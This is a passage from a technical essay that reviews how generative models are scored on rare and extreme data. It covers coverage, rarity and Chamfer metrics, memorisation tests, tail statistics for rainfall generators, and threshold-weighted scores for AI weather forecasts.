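*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated a more basic fault in precision and recall by comparing two sets drawn from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution. Both scores should have been near 1, but precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67.

Their replacements use only the balls around real images. The density score counts how many real balls each generated image falls in:

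density = (1/(kM)) × sum over generated images of the number of real balls containing the image

Here M is the number of generated images, and each ball is centred on a real image and extends to its k-th nearest neighbour. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image. On the same test, density was 1.06 and coverage was 0.97.

Dropping the balls around generated images matters because generators produce odd outputs, and one odd output can have an enormous ball. The storm record shows the effect, again with balls that reach to the nearest neighbour:

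| Generated storms | Precision | Recall | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight smallest, exactly right | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The same eight and one of 300 mm | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Only copies of the 20 mm and 160 mm storms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Adding one 300 mm storm raises recall to 1, because its ball stretches down to 35 mm and contains both real extremes. The coverage score doesn't change. When Naeem and colleagues added outliers to generated images of faces and bedrooms, at up to one outlier for every ten other images, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and more than 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

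A developer can also compute the coverage score on the real extremes alone, without the upward bias that makes FID unreliable on small sets. A real point is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours, among all the real and generated points, are all real. If the generator is perfect and the two sets are equally large, each neighbour is about equally likely to be real or generated, so the probability that a point is uncovered is about 1/2^k, or 3% for the recommended k of 5. This holds wherever the point lies, so a perfect generator should cover about 97% of the real extremes, the same share as for other real points.

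In a tail, a real value can count as covered even if the generator produces nothing as large. In the first row of the table, the 60 mm storm is covered because a generated 35 mm storm lies in its ball. With k = 5 and a single feature, a generator that never exceeds the sixth-largest real value can still cover all six of the largest.

Density has a worse problem, because a generator can raise it by making fewer extremes. A generated storm of 200 mm would fall in the ball around one real storm, while one of 22 mm would fall in three such balls. Naeem and colleagues intended something close to this, since they list robustness to outliers among the necessary properties of a good score. That is reasonable for a face data set with a few corrupted files, but density is calculated the same way whether an outlier is a corrupted file or a hundred-year flood. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with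 Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) goes further and limits the size of the balls around real outliers when it computes density.

### Scoring the rarity of single images

Large balls can also be useful, since they mark where real examples are scarce. *Rarity Score* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives each generated image the radius of the smallest real ball that contains it. An image outside every real ball gets no score, because Han and colleagues regard its fidelity as doubtful.

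In the storm record, a generated storm of 22 mm has a rarity of 1. Generated storms of 90 mm and 250 mm both have a rarity of 100, because the same ball contains them. A storm of 300 mm has no score. The rarity score can therefore identify unusual examples of what the record already contains, but it excludes events far enough from the record, whether or not they are physically possible.

The rarity score also lets researchers examine rare outputs separately. Han and colleagues generated 10,000 faces from each of five models and compared the average rarity of the top 0.1% to 1%. UnetGAN had the lowest averages across that range. In the top 0.1%, which is ten images, StyleGAN2 had a higher average than real photographs, with faces that wore crowns and hair bands or had microphones in front of them. It's hard to know whether that is a success, because a generator that makes rare things too often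 would also exceed the real average.

Which images count as rare also depends on the encoder. With VGG-16 features, the rarest faces tended to wear colourful face paint. With DINO features, they looked in unusual directions, and with CLIP features, babies' faces were among the most ordinary. A rarity ranking of rainfall maps based on any of these encoders would not follow total rainfall unless that total happened to dominate the features.

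### Fourteen sanity checks

By 2025 there were at least six pairs of scores that measured realism and coverage separately, each meant to fix flaws in an earlier one. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested all twelve scores on 14 simple artificial problems, most of them taken from the papers that had proposed the fixes. In most checks, both sets contained 1,000 points.

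They fixed the pass criteria in advance so that a program could apply them to the average of ten runs. Some criteria concern the shape of the curve. For example, when the generated data move past the real data, the score must be at least 0.2 higher where the two coincide than at either end. Others require the score to be within 0.05 of the right answer where that answer is 0 or 1. Counted separately, there were 30 criteria for each score. Density met 18, the most of any score, while coverage met 13, precision 11 and recall 9.

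Five of the checks bear on outliers, tails or rarity. The table gives the criteria that each score met.

| Check | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlier added as the generated data move past the real data | Neither | Shape | Neither | Both |
| The same movement, with an identical heavy-tailed variable in both sets | Shape | Both | Both | Both |
| Generated data too narrow or too wide | Shape | Shape | Shape | Neither |
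| Nine of ten clusters become steadily rarer | Shape | Values | Neither | Both |
| A large difference in one variable, with up to 1,000 others identical | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The encouraging results for density and coverage on outliers and heavy tails concern robustness. A score passes the outlier check if the outlier barely changes it. In the heavy-tail check, the real and generated data have the same tails, so a score passes if it still detects a difference elsewhere. None of the 14 checks tests whether removing only a rare tail from the generated data lowers the score.

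The last row is the most worrying for studying extremes, because an extreme storm may differ from an ordinary one in only a few features. In this check, the generated points are 6 standard deviations away from the real ones on one variable, so the two sets hardly overlap. But with 1,000 more variables, two real points are typically about 44.7 apart, and a real and a generated point about 45.1. Individual distances vary by about 1, which hides the difference of 0.4. None of the twelve scores gave the steady low value the check requires. The two that came closest use a neural network trained on the real data to choose the features, which supports the case for testing a few well-chosen quantities instead of thousands.

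Räisä and colleagues argue that a score that fails on one simple problem at a time is unlikely to do better on data that combine several, so the failures matter even if real data look nothing like these problems. They accept that a score can be useful without passing every test, and conclude that these scores may help to compare two models but can't establish whether a model is good. Even in comparisons, the size of the data set matters. When both sets grew from 100 to 10,000 points, no score stabilized after 1,000.

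### Two pentagons and a plain distance

Vashist and colleagues give a counterexample in which the real data are the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The generated data are the centre itself and the corners of a second pentagon, rotated by 36 degrees and about 12% larger. No generated point coincides with a real one. When the ball around each point reaches to its nearest neighbour, precision, recall and the coverage score are all 1, and density is 2.5. The two sets also have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance is 0.

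The test on photographs is more informative than the one on pentagons, which were built to produce this result (five points leave a lot of room inside each ball). Vashist and colleagues encoded 5,000 varied photographs with an autoencoder, added increasing amounts of noise to the codes, and used DINOv2 features to compare the decoded pictures with the originals.

| Noise level | Precision | Recall | Coverage score | Chamfer-Fidelity (lower is better) |
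|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 31.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32.6 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 34.1 |
| 0.225 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 35.0 |

The damage was easy to see, but the ball-based scores hardly moved. The test is a little harsh on these scores because each damaged picture's original was in the reference set, and the 5,000 pictures lie far apart because they cover every kind of subject. But the tail of real data is just as sparse, so a damaged storm could also go undetected.

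The last column shows the replacement Vashist and colleagues propose. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. Neither score uses balls, so a sample that is further away always adds more to the average. For the pentagons, the two distances are 0.72 and 0.66 instead of 0.

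Chamfer distances can separate trained models that have similar FIDs. StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 have FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, but their Chamfer-Fidelity distances are 76.2 and 58.0, and their Chamfer-Coverage distances are 62.6 and 53.9. Recall gave some odd rankings of the same models, such as placing a one-step generator called IMM slightly above DiT-XL/2 (0.38 against 0.35), although IMM was worse on every other score in the comparison.

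An average distance still dilutes rare cases, but less severely than FID. If a generator omits a group that makes up a share ε of the real data, and each member of the group is then D further from its nearest generated neighbour, Chamfer-Coverage rises by εD, whereas the rise in FID is proportional to ε². The group used earlier was one case in a thousand, at 10 standard deviations on a single feature. With 50,000 real and 50,000 generated samples, a perfect generator would have a Chamfer-Coverage of about 0.0002, and one that omitted this group would have a clearly higher score of about 0.006.

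With 2,048 uncorrelated features, the advantage disappears. A member of the group is typically 64.0 from other members and 64.8 from points in the bulk. But the bulk has about a thousand times as many points, so the closest bulk point is usually closer than any other member of the group. Even if the generator reproduced the extremes perfectly, the nearest generated neighbour of an extreme would then be an ordinary sample. Leaving the extremes out would therefore change almost nothing.

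Photographs fall between these cases. When Vashist and colleagues removed half of ImageNet's classes from a set of real pictures, Chamfer-Coverage rose from 10.09 to 11.23. If the rise is proportional to the number of classes removed, removing one class in a thousand would raise it by about 0.002. The measure also responds weakly to wrong class frequencies. When they made a tenth of the classes twice as common, it rose only from 10.09 to 10.10, a far smaller proportional change than FID's. When those classes grew to 90% of the pictures, recall rose from 0.711 to 0.740 when it should have fallen.

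On a skewed quantity such as rainfall, one extreme can instead dominate the average. In the storm record, the generator that gets the eight smallest storms exactly right has a Chamfer-Coverage of 15 mm, of which 12.5 mm comes from the 160 mm storm. The generator that only copies two storms scores 8.3 mm and so appears better.

The separate distances may be more useful than their average. Vashist and colleagues list the real images furthest from any generated image, and average each image's distance over four models to find the images that all four miss. A developer could do the same for the ten wettest storms. Isolated storms are far even from other real storms, so the developer would need a baseline, such as each storm's distance to the nearest storm in a second real sample of the same size.

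### Matching real and generated images one to one

A few generated images can "cover" many real ones, because neither the coverage score nor Chamfer-Coverage limits how often the same generated image counts. *CADMA* (2026) adds that limit. It uses the balls around real images to pair real images with generated ones, making as many pairs as possible with each image in at most one pair. The new coverage score is the share of real images that are paired.

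The images without partners show what went wrong. A real image is uncovered if its ball contains no generated image. If the ball contains some, but they are all paired with other real images, the generator makes that kind of image too rarely. The paired score is closer than recall to what an insurer needs because it depends on how often the generator makes each kind of image. In tests with known answers, the paired score was off by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.209 for the older coverage score and 0.035 for the clipped version.

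The method showed that StyleGAN-XL made too many red cars, too few ostrich-like birds, and no old-style aircraft or roosters of certain kinds in a sample of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. These results concern rare categories rather than extreme values.

The method works less well for extreme values. To stop outliers from having huge balls, *CADMA* caps every radius at the average radius. In the storm record, the cap is 14.1 mm, which helps because the 35 mm storm no longer covers the 60 mm one. But a real extreme then counts as covered only if the generator produces a sample within 14.1 mm of it, and with few extremes even a perfect generator will often miss. The recommended balls reach to the 70th neighbour, which is also a problem when the record has only ten extremes. The total is still a share of all real images, so a group that makes up one in a thousand of them can change it by only about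 0.001.

### Copies of extremes

A generator that copies training examples does well on nearly all of these scores. If the reference set contains the training data, a copy lies at distance 0 from a real image and at the centre of that image's ball. Copying extreme examples raises the scores most. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that a generator which returns only the two training points furthest apart has a precision of 1 and a recall of about 1, since the balls around those two points contain all the other points. The last row of the storm table is an example.

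Researchers have therefore tried to measure copying separately, but the obvious measure conflicts with the measure of fidelity. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) uses the average distance from each generated image to the nearest training image as a "generalization score", where higher is better. Chamfer-Fidelity uses the same kind of distance, but lower is better. Distance alone can't establish whether an image close to the training data is a copy or an accurate new sample, or whether a distant one shows a new kind of storm or nonsense.

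Many tests instead compare distances. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) counts a sample as memorised if

(distance to nearest training point)² ≤ c × (distance to second-nearest training point)²

for some c between 0 and 1. This breaks down around isolated extremes. With c = 0.1, a generated storm of 190 mm is 30 mm from the 160 mm storm and 130 mm from the next, and 900 is less than a tenth of 16,900. A storm wetter than anything on record thus counts as a copy. A storm of 22.3 mm, only 0.3 mm from a real one, does not.

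Stein and colleagues tested three published memorisation measures on models trained on CIFAR-10, where they had already found copied images by a direct search. All three measures responded to copying in an artificial test that moved every sample steadily closer to a training image. On actual models, two gave inconsistent results, while the third, C_T, usually moved in the right direction.

Stein and colleagues then replaced the training images with test images, which the models had never seen and so couldn't have copied. They could do this for two of the measures, including C_T, and the results hardly changed, so those measures were mostly not detecting memorisation. They suspect that C_T mainly detected lost variety and that the other measure mainly detected fidelity. They recommended searching for copies directly, using a pixel distance adjusted for how close other training images are,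 although this takes a lot of work and tuning. Their own search found copies on CIFAR-10 but no conclusive pixel-level copies on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms.

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) improves on earlier work by using a swap of training and held-out images as the test for copying. Before training, the experimenter splits the images at random and trains the model on one part. If the model's outputs don't depend on which images it saw, swapping the two parts should make no systematic difference. Poor fidelity and lost variety affect both parts alike, so they are no longer mistaken for copying. With this comparison, every statistic in the study detected all four generators that reproduced their training images.

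A model can overfit to its training images without reproducing any of them, and some of the statistics that detected copying also detected this kind of overfitting. Counting only near-duplicates separated the two better, but for borderline models the result sometimes changed with the cutoff for a near-duplicate.

The random split needs enough examples on both sides. If the record contains only one 160 mm storm, it can fall on only one side, and a single copied storm would barely change a statistic computed over thousands of samples. Judging whether the model copied that storm requires a score for each image. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) found that existing measures struggle to establish whether a model has memorised a specific image, and they propose a per-image score that does this. They developed it for diffusion models of ordinary pictures, so its accuracy on isolated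 weather extremes is unknown.

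## Measures that test extremes directly

All the scores so far cover a whole set of images, and rare events make up so little of the set that they barely change the scores. Engineers who size dams and drains instead choose one quantity that matters, such as a catchment's daily rainfall, set a high threshold, and compare only the values above it. The survey by Gu and colleagues lists more than a dozen measures for synthetic rare events, including FID and reconstruction loss. Nearly all the ones that test the tail itself use this method.

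### Same mean and variance, different floods

Two hypothetical generators simulate daily rainfall. The light-tailed one produces rain on 30% of days, and the chance of more than x mm in a day is 0.3e^(−x/10). The heavy-tailed one produces rain on 40% of days, and the chance of more than x mm is 0.4(1 + x/30)^(−5).

| | Light-tailed | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (mm) | 3 | 3 |
| Variance (mm²) | 51 | 51 |
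| 90th percentile (mm) | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| 99th percentile (mm) | 34.0 | 32.7 |
| 99.9th percentile (mm) | 57.0 | 69.4 |
| 99.99th percentile (mm) | 80.1 | 127.6 |
| Days above 60 mm in a century | 27 | 60 |
| 100-year level (mm) | 93 | 174 |

The Fréchet distance between the two generators' daily totals is exactly 0, but a culvert built for the light-tailed generator's 100-year day would overflow about once every eight years under the other generator.

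The simplest tail measure is the exceedance frequency, a count of the days beyond the threshold. If the days are independent, a count of N has a typical error of about √N. A century of output from each generator then gives 27 ± 5 and 60 ± 8 days above 60 mm, which is a clear difference. With ten years of output, the counts are 2.7 ± 1.6 and 6.0 ± 2.5, and the difference is no longer clear. Real storms last for days, so the days are not independent and the true errors are larger.

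A quantile plot shows where two distributions differ. It plots values of equal rank from two samples against each other, so identical distributions give points along the diagonal. For these two generators, the points stay close to the diagonal up to the 99th percentile and then bend sharply away. The last few points of any such plot are unreliable because the largest values vary widely between samples. In 90% of century-long samples from the heavy-tailed generator, the wettest day has between 134 and 340 mm of rain.

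Gu and colleagues describe an error measure that reduces the plot to a single number. It takes the largest values in each set, say the top 1%, pairs them by rank (largest with largest, second with second, and so on), and averages the squared differences between their logarithms. The values must be paired by rank because random pairing would penalise even a perfect generator. As in reconstruction loss, the logarithms keep one very large day from dominating the result.

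### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a poor choice

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a popular way to compare extremes. For each value x, it compares the share of each set at or below x, and it reports the largest difference. Gu and colleagues argue that it is well suited to extreme data because it can detect large discrepancies in the tail.

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, is insensitive to differences among the largest values. For two samples of 1,000, the gap must exceed about 0.061 to be significant at the 5% level. But both curves end at 1, so where both are above 0.999, they differ by less than 0.001. Each sample would need about 3.7 million values for a gap of 0.001 to be significant. Multiplying the largest of 1,000 values by ten, or by a million, changes the test statistic by at most 0.001.

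The test would separate the two rainfall generators by their dry days rather than their extremes. The largest gap between the curves is 0.10, at 0 mm, because one generator has more dry days. Above 34 mm, the curves are never more than 0.001 apart.

The remedy is to discard all values below the threshold and compare the distributions of the rest. For days above 34 mm, the largest gap between the two generators' distributions becomes 0.13. A gap of that size reaches significance with about 230 such days from each generator, or about 64 years of rain.

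The Wasserstein distance, also called the transport distance, depends on how far apart values are as well as how many differ. In one dimension, it is the average absolute gap between values of equal rank. The distance between the two generators is 0.49 mm. The top 1% of days contributes only 0.05 mm of that, although the average gap within that 1% is 4.8 mm.

With several variables, the choice of restriction affects what the distance measures. One version that Gu and colleagues describe keeps the points furthest from the origin, then rescales them to length 1 before measuring the distance. This compares the mix of variables in extreme events but ignores their size, so it needs a second measure for size.

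### The generalised Pareto distribution

Counting stops working beyond the largest value in the record, where every count is 0. Extreme value theory offers a way past this. For most familiar distributions, whatever the shape of the bulk, the amounts by which values exceed a threshold approach a single family of curves as the threshold rises. This is the generalised Pareto distribution. If a day has passed the threshold u, the chance that it also exceeds x is

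(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how far past the threshold the values typically go. The shape ξ determines what happens further out:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. With ξ = 0.2, doubling an already very high level makes it about 32 times rarer.
- If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), and every further σ millimetres cuts the chance by the same factor, about 2.7.
- If ξ is negative, there is a hard upper limit at u + σ/|ξ|.

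The variance is infinite when ξ is 1/2 or more. The Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which had a Fréchet distance of 0 from the normal, has ξ = 1/3.

The N-year return level is the amount that a day exceeds with probability 1/(365N). If a fraction p of days passes the threshold, the level is

x_N = u + (σ/ξ)((365Np)^ξ − 1)

or u + σ ln(365Np) when ξ is 0. To estimate it, an analyst keeps the wettest 1% of days, finds the σ and ξ that make their excesses most probable, and inserts them. For the light-tailed generator, u = 34.0, σ = 10 and ξ = 0, so the 100-year level is 34.0 + 10 ln 365 = 93 mm. For the heavy-tailed one, u = 32.7, σ = 12.5 and ξ = 0.2, which gives 174 mm. The light-tailed generator exceeds 174 mm about once in 330,000 years.

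Those are the true values. An analyst who has only a sample will get something near them, with these standard errors:

| Length of sample | Days above threshold | Light-tailed (mm) | Heavy-tailed (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | about 37 | 93 ± 21 | 174 ± 81 |
| 100 years | 365 | 93 ± 7 | 174 ± 25 |
| 10,000 years | 36,500 | 93 ± 0.7 | 174 ± 2.5 |

The errors come from the standard large-sample formula, so the error in the first row, which is based on 37 days, is only approximate. The true uncertainty there extends further above the estimate than below it. The heavier tail is also harder to measure.

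In this example the generalised Pareto formula holds exactly above any threshold. For real rainfall it is an approximation that improves as the threshold rises, so a low threshold biases the estimate and a high one leaves too few days to fit. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2025) measured this bias using 10,560 years of weather over the United States, generated with ACE2, an AI model trained on a reconstruction of past weather. That was enough to read the 1,000-year and 10,000-year levels almost directly from the sorted values and check the fitted levels against them. Fits to the 499 wettest days at each place, or fewer, agreed well with the direct values, while fits to more days gave levels that were somewhat too high. The most common method in practice, which fits a related curve to the wettest day of each year, gave levels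 that were far too high in the wettest places.

A rate of 499 days in 10,560 years is about one day every 21 years. A century-long record would contain about five such days, which is too few to fit the tail of a distribution.

### How little a short record settles

A ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing no 100-year day. Its absence is weak evidence, since ten years without an event are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any frequency up to about three in ten years. Fitting a curve helps by using data on lesser extremes, but the first row of the table shows how limited that help is. If the heavy-tailed generator were the real climate and the analyst had ten years of data, the light-tailed generator's 93 mm would be only one standard error from the estimate of 174 mm. Although one of the two generators would leave the town under water, a developer can't tell from a ten-year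 record which is right.

Generating more data doesn't solve this problem. With ten thousand generated years, we can estimate the generator's own 100-year level to within a few millimetres, but we still can't tell whether that level is correct. Paciorek and Cooley express the same reservation about their ensemble, whose usefulness depends on how well the AI model mimics real weather.

Their longer runs did exceed the largest rainfall in the training data, which they count as encouraging. It may be, but *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026) treats similar behaviour as a fault. Its generator occasionally produced excessively large rainfall beyond the range of its training data. The paper explains that such models are unreliable where examples are sparse and have no cap on their output. A generator must be able to exceed its training record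 to be useful for unrecorded events, but exceeding it is not evidence that the generated extremes are correct.

### Extremes that coincide

Two rivers that flood on the same day do more damage than two that flood in different years. The extremal correlation χ measures this. For a high quantile q, it starts from

χ(q) = chance that Y is above its q quantile, given that X is above its own

and χ itself is the limit as q approaches 1. Suppose two towns each have a one-in-100 day. If χ(0.99) is 0.5, both have one together on one day in 200. If the towns are independent, it is one day in 10,000. Some papers report the extremal coefficient θ instead, which equals 2 − χ.

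Correlation is a bad guide to χ. If X and Y are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, χ(q) falls from about 0.37 for one-in-100 days to 0.13 for one-in-100,000 days, and its limit is 0. A generator that matched every covariance but gave the extremes this normal dependence would make the two towns' worst days coincide too rarely, and an insurer with customers in both towns that relied on it would hold too little capital.

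*Modelling and simulating spatial extremes by combining extreme value theory* (2021) tested a GAN this way. It compared extremal correlations between 100 randomly chosen places and, for six pairs, the full pattern of joint extremes. The GAN came close for all six, apart from some bias for one pair with moderately linked rainfall. A standard statistical model, the Brown–Resnick process, failed on three. The result looks solid, but it relied on 1,950 test samples, which are available from a climate simulation but not from a rain gauge. An extremal correlation (χ) near 0.5, estimated from the ten wettest days of a 1,000-day record, has a standard error of about 0.16. Gu and colleagues also report that a GAN for wind captured the general structure but underestimated the dependence between the most extreme events.

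### The forecaster's dilemma

A forecast is tied to a particular day, so one can check it against what happened. Testing forecasts of extremes only on the days when an extreme occurred is misleading.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a small simulation. Each outcome is a predictable part plus noise of variance 2/3. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. An "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5.

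| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the overall average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

When forecasts are scored only on the highest 5% of outcomes, a forecaster who always predicts extremely high values scores best. Selecting cases by their outcome picks those in which the noise happened to be large and positive, and it discards all the cases in which that forecaster raised a false alarm.

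The cure is to keep every case but count only the part of the error that lies beyond the threshold. For a forecast that gives a whole distribution, F(z) being the probability of an outcome at or below z, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It adds up the squared gap between F(z) and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. The threshold-weighted version adds up the gap only above the threshold t:

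∫ from t to ∞ of (F(z) − step(z))² dz

It is a proper score, which means that no forecast can be expected to score better than the true distribution. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the perfect forecast scores 0.018 and the extremist's forecast scores 0.575.

An example from Van Velthoven and colleagues shows the mechanism. The local heat record is 40 °C, and a forecast is a bell curve centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Adding a more cautious forecast centred on 38 °C gives these scores above 40 °C, where lower is better:

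| Forecast centred on | If the day reaches 43 °C | If the day reaches 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 38 °C | 2.98 | 0.0001 |

The hot forecast always scores better when only record days are counted. When the other days are included, it scores better only if the temperature reaches 43 °C on more than about 28% of all the days counted.

The choice of score has decided real disputes about AI weather models. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, scored the same forecasts in several ways. Each model issued a single value per place and time. HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre, generally came first when only observed records counted. At longer lead times it came well behind all three AI models on a threshold-weighted squared error. For heat records, the reason is plain from the counts:

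| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that didn't happen | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES forecasts too many heat records and the AI models too few. Scoring only the observed records hides the first fault.

The threshold-weighted squared error isn't neutral either. It comes from *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021), which splits the squared error into a part below the threshold and a part above it. With a threshold of 40 °C, forecasting 39 °C when 41 °C occurs gives a penalty of 1, while forecasting 41 °C when 39 °C occurs gives a penalty of 3. Someone who fears a missed heatwave more than a false alarm would want the opposite. Biegert and colleagues found that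 the models contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mostly in how readily they forecast them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) removes that difference by recalibrating every model's forecasts the same way before comparing them, and finds AI models the most informative in most settings.

Forecasts that give a range of outcomes do better, but their scores also need to be broken down. Van Velthoven and colleagues evaluated two-day forecasts of heat at least two standard deviations beyond the local record. Google's WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted score 61% better than the physics-based ensemble's, but its ordinary CRPS was 18% worse on the records that were actually broken. The physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat 8.3 times too often, and WeatherNext 2 about a third too rarely, so most of the gain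 came from avoiding false alarms. Avoiding them makes a forecast more useful, but doesn't show that it predicts major heatwaves accurately. Only 28 observed cases were that extreme, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave.

A forecast can pass the ordinary calibration test and still be unreliable for extremes, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains, so it helps to check calibration in the tail separately. If a model gives many days a 2% chance of more than 100 mm of rain, about 2% of those days should get that much. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) develops a formal version of this check and applies it to European rainfall.

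Threshold-weighted scores are less useful for a generator that isn't forecasting any particular day. The score remains proper if one treats the generator as issuing the same forecast every day. But the expected penalty for a wrong distribution is the squared difference between the true and generated curves, summed over the tail, and squaring makes the small differences there even smaller. If rainfall follows the heavy-tailed generator's distribution, the light-tailed generator scores only about 0.04% worse above 60 mm, even though its 100-year level is little more than half the correct one. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores often had no more power than unweighted ones to detect a wrong tail. Return levels and counts are more informative for such a generator.

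### When the bulk and the tail disagree

The oldest complaint about GANs and extremes is that the latent vector, z, limits how heavy the output's tails can be. A typical generator is piecewise linear, so its output grows at most in proportion to z far from the centre. If z is normally distributed, the output's tail is about as thin as a normal distribution's, whatever the training data. *Pareto GAN* (2021) describes this as an implicit assumption about tails and changes the generator so that it can produce heavy ones. *Simulation of Multivariate Extremes* (2025) reviews several GANs of this kind, including HTGAN, which uses heavy-tailed latent variables.

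Diffusion models also start from normal noise, and the same fix of replacing it works up to a point. *Adapting Noise to Data* (2025) trained models on 100,000 small weather maps and compared generated rainfall with real rainfall, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance restricted to the most extreme 0.1% at each end. The distance was 0.21 with normal noise, and 0.10 and 0.04 with Student t noise and a noise distribution learned from the data.

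A heavier tail isn't always better, though. *E4GEN* (2026) estimated ξ for two diffusion models of time series and found that the standard model's tail was too light and the heavy-tailed model's was too heavy. The heavy-tailed model also overrepresented the most common kinds of extreme event and underrepresented the less common ones, which an estimate of ξ alone would not show. In theory, too, errors that build up over the denoising steps can cancel the benefit of a better start when data are limited (*Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, 2026).

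Recent weather models show more clearly that a model with a better overall score can be worse at predicting extremes. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' comparison, two AI ensembles, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, were nearly 20% worse than the physics-based ensemble at two-day wind forecasts overall, but 19% and 16% better, respectively, for winds beyond local records.

Legasa, Doury and colleagues (2026) report the opposite case in *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches*. They trained two diffusion models to turn coarse weather patterns into detailed rainfall maps of France, as a regional climate model does. Over 96 simulated years, the maps had the right amount of detail at every scale, and even the 99.9th percentile of rainfall averaged over the region was within about 1 mm of the climate model's. They then drew 1,000 maps from each diffusion model for the weather on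 the day with the heaviest rain at any single point. At the worst point, the climate model's rain exceeded the highest of the 1,000 draws by 55 mm for one diffusion model and 51 mm for the other.

Legasa and colleagues conclude that such models can't yet represent the most severe extremes reliably. They may well be right, but they chose the day by its outcome, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. Even with a perfect model, the true value at a given point would exceed all 1,000 draws on one day in 1,001, or about 35 days in 96 years, and the record day is an obvious candidate. How far the true value falls outside the draws is therefore more informative than the fact that it does. Counting how often this happens over all days would settle the question.

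The same study also tested a much cruder model, which draws the rain at each point independently. Its maps were broken and speckled, and no forecaster would mistake them for real weather, yet it covered the extremes at individual points better than any other model tested. A model can therefore cover extremes well at each point without producing realistic maps.

Some generators do pass these tests. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) reports a close match in the extreme tails for temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind. However, its model generates monthly averages, and averaging over a month removes most of the difficulty of reproducing daily extremes.

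### Tests by use

Researchers can also judge a generator by whether its output helps with its intended task. Gu and colleagues describe a study by Karimanzira that trained a GAN on floods in Germany's Ahr valley, with the conservation of water built into its training. Adding the generated floods to the real ones made a flood forecast follow the observed flow more closely and made its uncertainty ranges more reliable. This kind of test comes close to measuring what a user wants to know, and it doesn't require agreement on an encoder or a distance.

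Testing synthetic data by training a predictor on it can still mislead. *TailBooster* (2026) generates records of extreme flight delays and discards any that are operationally impossible, such as a short flight time over a long distance. Predictors trained on these records had errors 29–57% lower on extreme arrival delays than predictors trained on ordinary synthetic data. But a predictor trained mostly on long delays will predict long delays, which makes it look good on a test made up of them. Errors on ordinary flights should therefore be reported as well.

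In their study of Texas storms, Tsao and colleagues also modelled the resulting floods. They scaled 39 historical storms to the same 24-hour total, 429 mm, and ran each through a model of two Houston catchments. The middle 80% of peak flows ranged from 4,090 to 10,135 cubic metres per second because the rain fell at different times and in different places. A generator could therefore match the 100-year rainfall exactly and still give the wrong flood, which is a good reason to set the threshold on flow rather than rainfall where a flood model exists.

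The next experiment tested whether extra storms could fill the gaps in a short record. A held-out flood counted as covered if some storm in the catalogue gave a similar peak at a similar time. Twelve historical storms covered 72% of the held-out floods, and adding eight variants of each raised this to 97%. With 39 historical storms, coverage was already 98%, so adding variants made little difference. The variants were perturbed copies of the historical storms, used in place of the diffusion model's output. The gain shows that more variety helps when the record is short, and it sets a simple baseline that the diffusion model has yet to beat.

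## A published case: generating extreme rainfall

Bhatia and colleagues designed ExGAN to generate rainfall maps as extreme as the user asks for. They scored it with FID and latent-search reconstruction loss on real extremes held out of training, and ExGAN beat an ordinary GAN on both. They concluded from these results that ExGAN "generalizes better to unseen extreme scenarios".

### How ExGAN works

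The data are daily maps of rainfall over the United States, reduced to 64 by 64 cells. The training maps cover 2010 to 2016, about 2,557 days. The test maps cover the days from January 2017 to August 2020 whose total rainfall exceeded the 95th percentile of the training years.

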